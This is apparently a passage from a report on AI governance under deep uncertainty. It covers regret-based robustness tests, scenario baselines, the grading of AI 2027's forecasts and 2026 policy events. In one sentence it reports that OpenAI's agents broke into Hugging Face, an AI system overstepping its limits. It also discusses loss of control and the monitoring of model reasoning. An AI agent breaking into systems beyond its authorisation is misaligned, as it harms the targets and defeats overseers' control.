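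Under deep uncertainty, Lempert and colleagues look for a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. They argue that the usual approach, predicting the most likely future and choosing the best policy for it, can end in gridlock over the assumptions or in a policy that fails when something unexpected happens.

Analysts compare options across futures using regret, an idea from the statistician L. J. Savage. An option's regret in a given future is the best result any listed option achieves there, minus the option's own result. It is how much better people could have done if they had known what was coming. Analysts can also divide regret by the best result, since falling short by $100 matters more when the best choice earns $200 than when it earns $1 million.

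Suppose an official is comparing a law that requires companies to test models before release, a licensing system for large training runs, and a treaty in which the United States and China cap those runs. She considers one future in which AI progress stalls, one in which progress is steady and the rivalry between the two countries is mild, and one in which they race to superintelligence. The table uses invented scores from 0 to 100.

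| Option | Stall | Steady progress | Race | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing law | 80 | 50 | 10 | 46.7 | 60 |
| Licensing | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Treaty | 30 | 70 | 70 | 56.7 | 50 |

The treaty has the highest average score. But if progress stalls, it holds back useful products for no benefit and scores 50 points below the testing law. Licensing is never the best option, but it always scores within 30 points of the best, so it has the smallest worst-case regret.

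Someone who was sure of the odds would have no reason to choose licensing, whatever those odds were. The average of the testing law's and the treaty's scores is 55, 60 and 40 across the three futures, which is at least as high as licensing's score in each, so one of the two must have an expected score at least as high as licensing's. Licensing makes sense as insurance for an official who can't settle on any odds, or for a committee whose members hold different odds and could all accept a loss of 30 points.

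The rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case regret has known faults, and Lempert and colleagues list several in a note. It can give too much weight to unlikely disasters, and members of a group can manipulate the result by misstating how likely they think each future is. The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a complete halt to AI development, which scores 0 in the stall, 20 under steady progress and 100 in the race. The halt is a poor choice because its regret is 80 if progress stalls. But it raises the best achievable result in the race to 100, so the largest regret for licensing rises from 30 to 60. The treaty's largest regret is still 50, so the treaty now wins. An advocate of the treaty could therefore help it by proposing a more extreme option.

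Another rule, max-min, picks the option whose worst score is highest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of methods in climate economics, says this rule often leads to decisions that are too conservative. This could happen with the official's table if she added a fourth future in which catastrophe is almost unavoidable, and the testing law scored 5 while the other two options scored 4. Max-min would then pick the testing law because of a one-point difference in that future. The regret rule would still pick licensing, since no option could have achieved much there.

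### Finding the futures where a policy fails

When a proposal is tested against only three futures, the result depends heavily on who chose them. Lempert and colleagues instead had a computer generate a large number of futures by combining different assumptions about how the world works. They ran a candidate policy through these futures, identified what the ones with high regret had in common, revised the policy and repeated the process. They preferred to include some implausible futures, because an analyst can discard those later, whereas the policy might fail in a future that was left out.

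They demonstrated this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. The two most important unknowns were how fast the economy would grow and how fast pollution per unit of output would fall. One candidate policy, Slight Speed-Up, made pollution per unit of output fall one percentage point a year faster. They compared it with 15 alternatives across 121 combinations of the two unknowns. Its regret was mild in almost all of them when they considered only human development in rich countries. When they also counted poorer countries and the environment, it did badly in futures where the economy grew faster than pollution per unit of output fell. A second policy, Crash Effort, did well in those futures but was an overreaction in futures where the problem would largely have gone away without it.

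No fixed amount of effort worked across all the futures, so the researchers tried policies that adapt. The best of these, Safety Valve, set ten-year environmental targets, adjusted policy each year to meet them, and eased off if the cost became too high. It did well in nearly all the futures but failed in a few. They considered probabilities only at this point, asking how likely those few futures would have to be for another policy to be the better choice. It is easier to agree on whether the chance exceeds that threshold than on the exact chance. If the threshold is 30 percent, people who estimate 2 percent and 10 percent would choose the same policy.

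The race model from earlier in the report is simple enough for an analyst to go through the same steps by hand. In that model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. American chip controls could widen the lead but also raise enmity. Suppose they add 0.1 to the lead and 0.2 to enmity. The analyst can then consider every starting combination of lead and enmity, with enmity no higher than 0.8 so that it stays within the model's limit of 1 after the increase.

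- With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the controls cut the chance of disaster from 75 to 70 percent.
- With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, they raise it from 20 to about 29 percent.

Across a few more combinations, the controls help when the lead is less than half the enmity, where the chance of disaster was already above 50 percent. They do harm in futures that were already fairly safe, where the lead is more than half the enmity, unless the lead is so large that the leader is completely safe with or without them.

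The analyst can now revise the policy so that the United States combines the controls with something that keeps the rise in enmity to 0.1, such as a credible promise to share the benefits of AI. The controls would then help in every future where the leader was not already completely safe, and do no harm in the rest.

### From grids to computer searches

Convergence Analysis, the research group behind the 2024 essay on scenario planning, argued that people working on AI governance should compare strategies across several futures because AI forecasts had been so unreliable. In one large survey, experts' answers varied widely and changed with the wording of the question. One analysis found that forecasts in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, though an analysis of different questions was more favourable. In a later tournament, experts and highly accurate forecasters debated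 the risks of AI for months, but their views didn't converge.

As analysts add unknowns, they soon have too many futures to consider one by one. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law whose variables made 486 combinations, so the researchers tested the law against each variable separately. That method misses how the variables interact. For example, twenty years to artificial general intelligence may look better than five, but the earlier date might be better if AI turns out to be easy to make safe. Another group listed 14 variables with 15,116,544 combinations. It surveyed experts and used morphological analysis, the technique behind the first British scenarios, to reduce the combinations to four scenarios. The result is only as reliable as the experts' forecasts, and scenario planning was meant to avoid relying on forecasts.

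Convergence Analysis acknowledged that scenario planning still needs some forecasting. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but most will work in only some, so someone has to judge which scenarios are more likely. The group responded that scenarios can show forecasters which questions matter.

*Rebooting AI Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed going further by using methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, the family that includes RAND's method. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) drew on the same literature to study AI developers' safety policies. But nobody appears to have published an AI equivalent of the 2003 demonstration. Such a study would generate a large set of futures by computer and search systematically for those in which a proposal fails. Existing software for scoring AI policies has a different purpose. In *An Instrument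 to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly a policy's text emphasises goals such as national security or competition, and deliberately don't assess whether the policy would work.

Climate researchers are well ahead. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), they built 100 differently structured models from the published literature, used them to derive candidate policies, and chose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all 100 models. They could do this because their field has decades of models to draw on. An equivalent for AI would rely on quantities such as enmity, which nobody can measure. This is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because the RAND method depends more on varied futures than on accurate ones. Even with wide ranges for its two unknowns, the race model showed where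 the chip controls would backfire.

### Four strategies for superintelligence

In AI governance, analysts have mostly compared a handful of scenarios by judgement. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, did this for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

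- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development anywhere, and eventually use them for a worldwide halt that could last decades.
- US National Project: the American government races to build superintelligence and then uses it to control AI development worldwide.
- Light-Touch: private companies keep developing AI with little government intervention. This is closest to a business-as-usual baseline.
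- Threat of Sabotage: rival powers keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

They then rate the level of four risks in each scenario. In the table, lock-in means that a harmful state of affairs, such as a stable global dictatorship, becomes permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
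| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, because nobody knows how to inspect an advanced system's goals and learning to do so may take decades. Only a halt would reliably provide that much time. A national project would keep the technology away from terrorists but would also lead to an arms race.

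They call Light-Touch untenable. Companies would race one another, foreign governments would steal their models, and developers would release powerful models that anyone could use, including people trying to make biological weapons. Governments would also be unlikely to leave such important military technology to private companies for long. (The White House's use of export controls to shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 fits this prediction.)

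Sabotage could slow AI down without much cooperation, but it would be stable only under narrow conditions. Security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to monitor the work and interfere. Each state would also have to be able to act before a rival could gain a decisive advantage.

The halt does at least as well as every other scenario in all four columns, so giving the risks different weights can't put another scenario ahead of it. The verdict therefore depends on the ratings, which are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and on what the table leaves out. They list drawbacks, including slower benefits from AI and the difficulty of achieving a halt. But the risk ratings assume that the halt exists and works, so they don't cover a halt that several countries refuse to join, or one that collapses after eight years. In this report's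 terms, the table covers effect much more fully than adoption or stability.

All the ratings are also based on the assumption that advanced AI is very hard to make safe. An analyst testing the four strategies across several futures would have to rate them again on the assumption that making it safe is easy. The risk of losing control would probably fall sharply for the national project and Light-Touch. The national project's risk of war would stay high, since rivals would fear an aligned American superintelligence too. The case for a halt would be weaker, because a halt would delay the benefits of AI for years to prevent dangers that other measures might handle.

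The off switch does better in that test than the halt. Barnett and Scher argue that people who doubt the danger of runaway AI should still want the ability to stop it, because the same tools would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Building a switch does not commit anyone to using it, but an authoritarian government could abuse it in any future. Barnett and Scher acknowledge this risk and think careful design and shared enforcement could reduce it.

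### When a mechanism is blocked

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applies a similar comparison to much smaller pieces of governance. Most existing rules are triggered by the computing power used to train a model, but Ansari examines 20 mechanisms for governing inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The four scenarios differ in who holds authority: a national regulator, a group of countries with an agreement, the AI industry regulating itself, or the cloud platforms and marketplaces through which customers reach the models.

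Each mechanism gets one of four ratings in each scenario. A lever is central to what those in charge can do, and a supporting mechanism adds another layer of protection. An irrelevant mechanism exists at least as an idea, but the actors in that scenario can't currently use it to regulate, often because no company offers it. A blocked mechanism needs something the scenario by its nature can't provide. The table shows five of the 20 mechanisms.

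| Mechanism | National regulator | International agreement | Industry self-regulation | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running models only in approved countries | Lever | Lever | Irrelevant | Lever |
| Secure hardware that certifies which model is running | Supporting | Lever | Blocked | Supporting |
| Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer | Irrelevant | Supporting | Blocked | Irrelevant |
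| Showing a model's reasoning to monitors | Supporting | Supporting | Lever | Supporting |
| Logging the sources a model used | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting |

Only three of the 80 ratings are "blocked", and all three are for verification mechanisms under industry self-regulation. The third mechanism, which is not in the table, would attach a hardware-backed certificate to each piece of work. A certificate is useful only if somebody independent vouches for it, and nobody does when companies write their own rules and check their own compliance. Countries with an agreement could set up a shared authority and accept each other's certificates, so the secure hardware becomes a lever there.

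The word "blocked" makes the obstacle sound firmer than it is. Ansari defines self-regulation as having no independent certifier, so companies that hired accredited auditors would no longer be in that scenario, and the mechanisms might become usable. Ansari also says that readers who find the distinction unconvincing can treat "blocked" as "irrelevant". The distinction is still useful when testing a proposal. A mechanism that is irrelevant because nobody has built it needs engineers, while a blocked one needs somebody to create an institution first, and a plan that leaves out that step will fail at the adoption stage.

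The ratings describe who could use a mechanism as of May 2026, not how well it would stop a determined cheater. The scenarios can coexist, because a country can regulate at home, join an agreement and use cloud platforms at the same time. Ansari therefore recommends combining them.

### Modest options and transformative ones

Of the 20 mechanisms, 11 have some use in all four of Ansari's scenarios. An official who chose only those would keep source logging, even though it is a lever in none of the scenarios. She would drop the rule that models run only in approved countries, which is a lever in three, and the secure hardware that an international agreement would most need.

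The main objection to testing for robustness is that analysts who look for options that do some good in every future will tend to choose modest ones. A treaty between the United States and China matters mostly in futures where the two would otherwise race, and in the others it may be a burden with little benefit. An incident-reporting law passes the test because it helps a little in most futures, although it might do almost nothing in the one where the stakes are highest.

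Lempert and colleagues concede part of this. They think robustness suits people who want to weigh possible gains against the risk of losses, as most long-term planners do. People who want to overturn the status quo may care more about the few futures where a huge gain is possible. Their examples are entrepreneurs and leaders of aggrieved nations, but the point also applies to people who expect business as usual to end in catastrophe. Someone who thinks the baseline leads to extinction would find little reassurance in a proposal that does slightly better in most futures.

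The strength of the objection depends on how the analyst measures robustness. Suppose there are ten equally likely futures, one of which is a race. A reporting law improves the outcome by 1 point in each of the other nine and has no effect in the race. A treaty worsens the outcome by 1 point in each of those nine and improves it by 50 in the race. If the analyst counts the futures that each option improves, the law does better, by nine to one. If she compares worst-case regret, the treaty does better, because it is never more than 2 points behind the law, while the law is 50 points behind the treaty in the race.

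A robust choice can be a drastic one. When climate researchers using 100 models minimised the worst-case regret, they arrived at faster cuts in emissions.

But the regret rule would pick the treaty even if the race had a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The usual reply to the objection is therefore to weight each future by how likely it is and how much is at stake. With ten equally likely futures, the treaty's expected gain is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.1 points, against 0.9 for the law. If the race had only a 1 percent chance, the treaty would lose about half a point on average and the law would gain about one. Their expected gains are equal when the chance of a race is about 4 percent.

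These weights bring back the disagreement that robust decision making was supposed to avoid, because people differ enormously over how likely a race to superintelligence is and how bad its worst outcome would be. If the analyst counted the lives of future generations, and the treaty therefore gained 5,000 points in the race instead of 50, the break-even probability would fall to 0.04 percent, and almost no argument about likelihood could count against the treaty. The best response is to leave the probabilities until last, as Lempert and colleagues did. An analyst who reports that the treaty is worth having if the probability of a race is above 4 percent, and how that threshold changes with the stakes, lets readers apply their own beliefs.

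The scores also assume that governments adopt the option. If the treaty had a one-in-ten chance of adoption in any future and the law six in ten, the expected gains would be 0.41 points for the treaty and 0.54 for the law, so the more modest law would come out ahead. The result changes again if adoption depends on the danger. Suppose governments would never sign the treaty in the nine calmer futures but had a 30 percent chance of signing it in the race. The treaty's expected gain would then be 0.1 × 0.3 × 50 = 1.5 points, because it would no longer lose points in the calmer futures.

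This favours an adaptive strategy, in which governments pass the modest law now, prepare the treaty, and sign it only if a race develops. The same reasoning applies to the off switch. But an adaptive strategy works only if the warning comes early enough to act on. Inspection tools for AI chips have to be ready before anyone can verify the treaty, so governments would have to start paying for them in the calmer futures too.

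## How a wrong baseline distorts the test

In the last calculation, the case for the treaty depended on how bad a race would be without it and how reluctant governments would be to sign. If the baseline is wrong about either, the verdict on the treaty is wrong too. Some of the government reluctance built into AI baselines comes from the rules analysts follow when writing them.

### Deadlock by construction

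If an analyst holds institutions fixed for ten years, every parliament keeps its present majority and every regulator keeps its present budget, so nothing that today's majority opposes can become law. A policy-off rule excludes some new laws from the outset. Writers also tend to leave out accidents and scandals, because any particular one is unlikely and would look contrived. But if an AI accident serious enough to change politics has a 10 percent chance each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 65 percent, so the quiet decade that looks like the neutral choice is the less likely outcome.

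In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its published material implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed that they did not. The project decided that all its forecasts would from then on describe what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

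The rule is sensible but easy to miss. On 10 November the AI Futures Project published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Under the August rule, the 2027 date holds only if nobody slows development. An analyst could use the forecast to work out how much time a slowdown would gain, but not as evidence that governments will fail to act, because the forecasters assumed there would be no slowdown.

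### Too bleak and too static

Suppose an analyst believes that business as usual carries a 60 percent chance of disaster, when the true figure is 20 percent. She tests a national project to build superintelligence that has a 40 percent chance of ending in disaster. The project appears to cut the risk by 20 percentage points, but it actually doubles the risk. A baseline that is too bleak makes every proposal look better than it is, especially drastic ones, because their own dangers look small by comparison.

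A baseline that is too static has the opposite effect and makes adoption look less likely than it is. Suppose governments have a 2 percent chance of signing a treaty in a decade without a serious accident and a 20 percent chance in a decade with one. If the chance of such an accident is 65 percent, the overall chance of signing is about 14 percent. An analyst who leaves accidents out of the baseline reports 2 percent, and a foundation deciding what to fund will probably drop the treaty.

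Many AI baselines may contain both errors, since they combine a catastrophe with governments that never change. The errors can then be hard to notice because they offset each other. If the treaty would cut the risk of disaster to 10 percent, the analyst expects a 50-point reduction with a 2 percent chance of adoption, or 1 point overall. The true figures are a 10-point reduction with a 14 percent chance, or 1.4 points. The totals are close, but the two sets of figures lead to different advice. Hers make the treaty look like a desperate long shot, when it is actually a moderately useful measure that somebody should have ready for the next accident.

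### The dispute over RCP8.5

In 2020, climate researchers argued publicly about whether their best-known baseline, RCP8.5, was too bleak. In this scenario, emissions keep rising until the extra heating of the planet reaches about 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Its designers meant it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientific papers and popular writing widely described it as business as usual, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research group.

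*Emissions*, a Nature comment by Hausfather and Peters (2020), asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. A month earlier, Hausfather had argued that business as usual would probably lead to about 3°C of warming, the low end of the 3 to 5°C range people typically cited. A policy that held warming to 2°C would avert 1°C against a 3°C baseline but 3°C against a 5°C baseline, so the choice of baseline could change whether the policy seems worth its cost.

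The climate scientist Michael Mann replied the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), pointing out that a Wall Street Journal op-ed had relied heavily on Hausfather's earlier piece to dismiss the need for rapid cuts in emissions. A milder baseline can also mislead, even if its figure is right, when readers treat three degrees as nothing to worry about. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought doing so would change little of substance.

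The main defence of the scenario itself appeared that August, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) found that the scenario's cumulative emissions were within 1 percent of the historical total, and that it was the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. They also considered its emissions in 2100 highly plausible. But the comparison depended on which scenarios they included. By the same method, two lower-emission scenarios from a newer set fit the near-term total much better than the new version of RCP8.5 does. A cumulative total also changes slowly, so a scenario can match it for decades and still be far off in 2100.

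Much of the dispute goes away once the purpose of the scenario is clear. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy wanted it for measuring physical risk over the next few decades, and an engineer designing a sea wall does need to know how bad things could get. An official estimating the benefit of a carbon tax needs to know what will probably happen without the tax. The British scenario Take-Off works well for finding out where a policy would fail, but measuring a policy's benefit against it alone would treat a stress test as a forecast.

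Baselines also go out of date when people act on the problem. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy accepted that the world had made some progress on emissions, and each step forward makes a no-policy scenario a worse description of business as usual. AI policy is younger than climate policy and changes faster, so an AI baseline may need replacing after one year rather than ten.

### How *AI 2027* has done

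*AI 2027* contains enough dates and numbers for its forecasts to be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a self-assessment from February 2026, compares the forecasts for 2025 with what happened. It gives each quantitative prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, it estimates that reality moved at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

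That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as forecast. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The project preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate the result, and this gave between 58 and 66 percent.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
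|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | about 0–2 months |

The coding score rose only about a fifth as much as predicted, while revenue was slightly higher than predicted. The length of coding task that AI systems could complete grew at the predicted pace when the project compared it with a central run of its model, but at only 66 percent of the pace shown in its originally published graph, which contained an error.

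By August 2026 the project judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90 percent of the story's speed, and used 75 percent as its central figure. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier 65 percent, because the project had dropped its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its computing predictions for late 2025 from the scoring. Part of the rise may come from that change.

The difference matters for testing proposals because it changes how much time there is to enact them. The project uses the term Automated Coder for an AI so good at coding that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 75 percent of the story's pace, Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. The American Congress that convenes in January 2027 would have about six months to pass a law before Automated Coder arrives in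 the first case and about a year in the second.

The story's forecasts about governments and companies are harder to grade because there are fewer of them. In the summer of 2026, China was supposed to "wake up", bring its AI projects together under the state and prioritize getting more computing power. The project, whose members say they are not China experts, concluded in August that this had apparently not happened. It may only be delayed. At 75 percent of the story's pace, events forecast for July 2026, 15 months after publication, would take 20 months and happen in December. But a government doesn't necessarily move at the speed of the technology, and the project's single pace figure can't distinguish a late event from one that will never happen.

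The project said its biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI. The survey it had chosen to measure that attention showed no rise, but the project thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year before and wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey. It was also unsure whether companies had reached the level of security it had forecast, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against its own AI agents.

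The forecast about the gap between companies probably matters most for a test. The project put the Chinese gap at about seven months on one index of capabilities, close to the six in the story, but the American companies were much closer together than it had expected. A reader doubted that any one company was in the lead, since each was ahead at something different. In the race model, a leader whose lead shrinks from six months to one has time for only a sixth of the precautions. An analyst who corrected only the story's dates would therefore still overrate any proposal that relies on the leader having time to spare, such as a voluntary pause.

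*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of its major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction, that openly available models would fade, bears on the essay's argument about rivalry between states. A baseline that relied on it would make any rule on downloadable models look less important than it is. The essay also forecast a government project to build AGI. None has appeared, but the deadline has not passed.

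### Deadlock from July to December 2026

The second half of 2026 is the closest thing so far to a real test of the deadlocked baseline. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta called for the US government to have tools for slowing AI if necessary, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

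The companies also acted. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and in September that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up.

Forecasts made just before the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were cautious. On 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) predicted that AI would be at the top of the agenda, and the rest of its headline advised against counting the two leaders out. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. The same day, Solender's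 *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their joint AI bill.

The table sets out what followed, with the earlier steps for comparison.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who has to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' letter | Nobody |
| August and September | OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI, until it decides otherwise |
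| September | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Nobody |
| September | White House accord with six technology companies | The six, voluntarily |
| 16 November | Tighter American limits on China's access to AI chips | Sellers of chips and of remote access to them |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi agree on "minimum guardrails" | Both armies, as far as the leaders keep their word |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model | Anthropic, until it decides otherwise |

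In September the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to talk about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Here SI is just Trump's preferred name for AI, but any limit on superintelligence would need an agreed definition. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November that they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

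US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the dialogue that he expected it to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The best-known result so far is a narrower agreement, announced by Bessent, that neither side should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has published a way of checking that the other complies.

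At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. In HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026), Kuo Yu-jen, a professor in Taiwan, was sceptical of all three of the leaders' meetings that year, judging that Beijing's goal had been to drag things out and keep talking. If he is right, the dialogue can continue during a deadlock and may even help to prolong it.

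The accord between Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia mainly concerns safety assessments by internal and external auditors. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) noted in December that the accord did not rule out regulation, and that Trump encouraged the industry to police itself. The chip rules are the only new measure in the table that is legally binding, and they restrain a rival's companies, not American ones. Governments in the British Take-Off scenario behave the same way.

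Anthropic's delay fits the deadlocked baseline less well. The company had argued in February against pausing alone, but Amodei announced on 30 November that it had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably its goals match what people intend). It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at spotting misuse. Its rivals did not wait; Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account hostile to Amodei's proposals.

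One company has moved first, but not very far. Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he proposes. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that would accept a limit but feared losing ground by keeping to it alone.

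Amodei's proposal would also give a government agency the power to block unsafe models and put independent evaluators inside the companies. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports his view that stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. From the other side, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei had not explained who would keep the regulators honest, and that rules only the largest laboratories could afford to follow would protect those laboratories from competitors.

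If an analyst dismissed a mandatory waiting period in June because the companies would lobby against it, part of that reason would no longer hold by December. Her other reasons still stand. AP expects Democrats to have a new chance to legislate when they retake Congress in 2027, perhaps with some Republican help, but it also expects Trump to resist anything that could hold the industry back. A more drastic bill from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would make companies suspend advanced development until regulators had set safety requirements, and would permanently outlaw superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will revive the bill in January.

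The deadlocked baseline therefore correctly predicted no binding limit on how American or Chinese developers build their most capable systems, but it would have been wrong about nearly everything short of such a limit. How much we should learn from this depends on how few resources the talks took, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose an analyst in June gave even odds to two views: that deadlock would last whatever happened, and that a crisis can open the way to agreement, as Wilkinson and colleagues hold. A binding limit within five months was unlikely even on the crisis view, so she gave its absence a 90 percent chance on that view and 99 percent on the deadlock view. When no limit has appeared by December, her probability for the crisis view falls only to 48 percent. The dialogue between the governments is stronger evidence. If she thought it had a 60 percent chance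 on the crisis view and 20 percent under lasting deadlock, she should now give the crisis view 73 percent. But if deadlocked governments would set up such a dialogue half the time, because talking requires little of them, she should give the crisis view only 52 percent.

The incident in July was also much smaller than the crises that Wilkinson and colleagues described, such as a frozen financial market, so the second half of 2026 was only a weak test of their argument. Substantial commitments from the dialogue would distinguish the two views. IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. A joint trial of inspection equipment would be good evidence against deadlock, but another summit statement would be hardly any.

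### Baselines that change what they describe

Forecasts about AI can affect what happens because governments read them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2025 that forecasts of a race between the United States and China encourage the two countries to race. Richard Ngo made a similar complaint about *AI 2040*. The argument is plausible because a race depends on what each side expects of the other, and an official who reads that Beijing will soon nationalise its AI companies has a reason to hurry.

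The effect can grow as an analyst updates her forecast. Suppose the chance of a race would be 20 percent if nobody published a forecast, and every 10 points in a published forecast add 7 points to the real chance. If she publishes a forecast of 20 percent, the chance rises to 34 percent. If she updates her forecast to 34 percent, the chance rises to about 44 percent. If she keeps updating, both figures settle at about 67 percent. Her forecast is then accurate, but about 47 of those 67 points come from publishing it.

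A published forecast can also make the disaster it predicts less likely. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, hopes that researchers who one day face the choice in the story will remember it and choose differently. Suppose a disaster has an 80 percent chance if nobody hears a warning, and every 10 points in a published forecast lower that chance by 6 points. An analyst who publishes "80 percent" cuts the chance to 32 percent, and she will probably look like an alarmist afterwards. The only accurate forecast is 50 percent. A forecaster who cared most about her record would publish that figure, and the disaster would then have a 50 percent chance instead of 32 percent.

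One story can have both effects, depending on what readers take from it. In the race model, a government that concludes from *AI 2027* that coming second is fatal has a higher enmity and takes fewer precautions. If it concludes instead that the winner loses control of its own AI, its enmity is lower and it takes more. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The employees' letter and Amodei's essays show people inside the industry acting on warnings, though the break-in at Hugging Face may have influenced them more than any scenario did. In November, Bessent was still talking about the need to stay ahead of China.

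A scenario that doesn't come true is hard to judge, because it may have been a wrong forecast or a warning that people acted on. It helps to judge its predictions for the period before people changed course separately from those for the period after. If capabilities and the gaps between companies developed as the scenario described, and the people who then changed course say they had it in mind, its failure to come true counts in its favour. If capabilities never developed that way, the scenario was wrong rather than averted.

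Predictions of deadlock can come true in the same way. A government that concludes in 2027 that no treaty is possible has no reason to pay for inspection tools. If a serious accident then makes both sides willing to sign in 2028, the tools will not be ready, and the talks may well fail as the baseline predicted.
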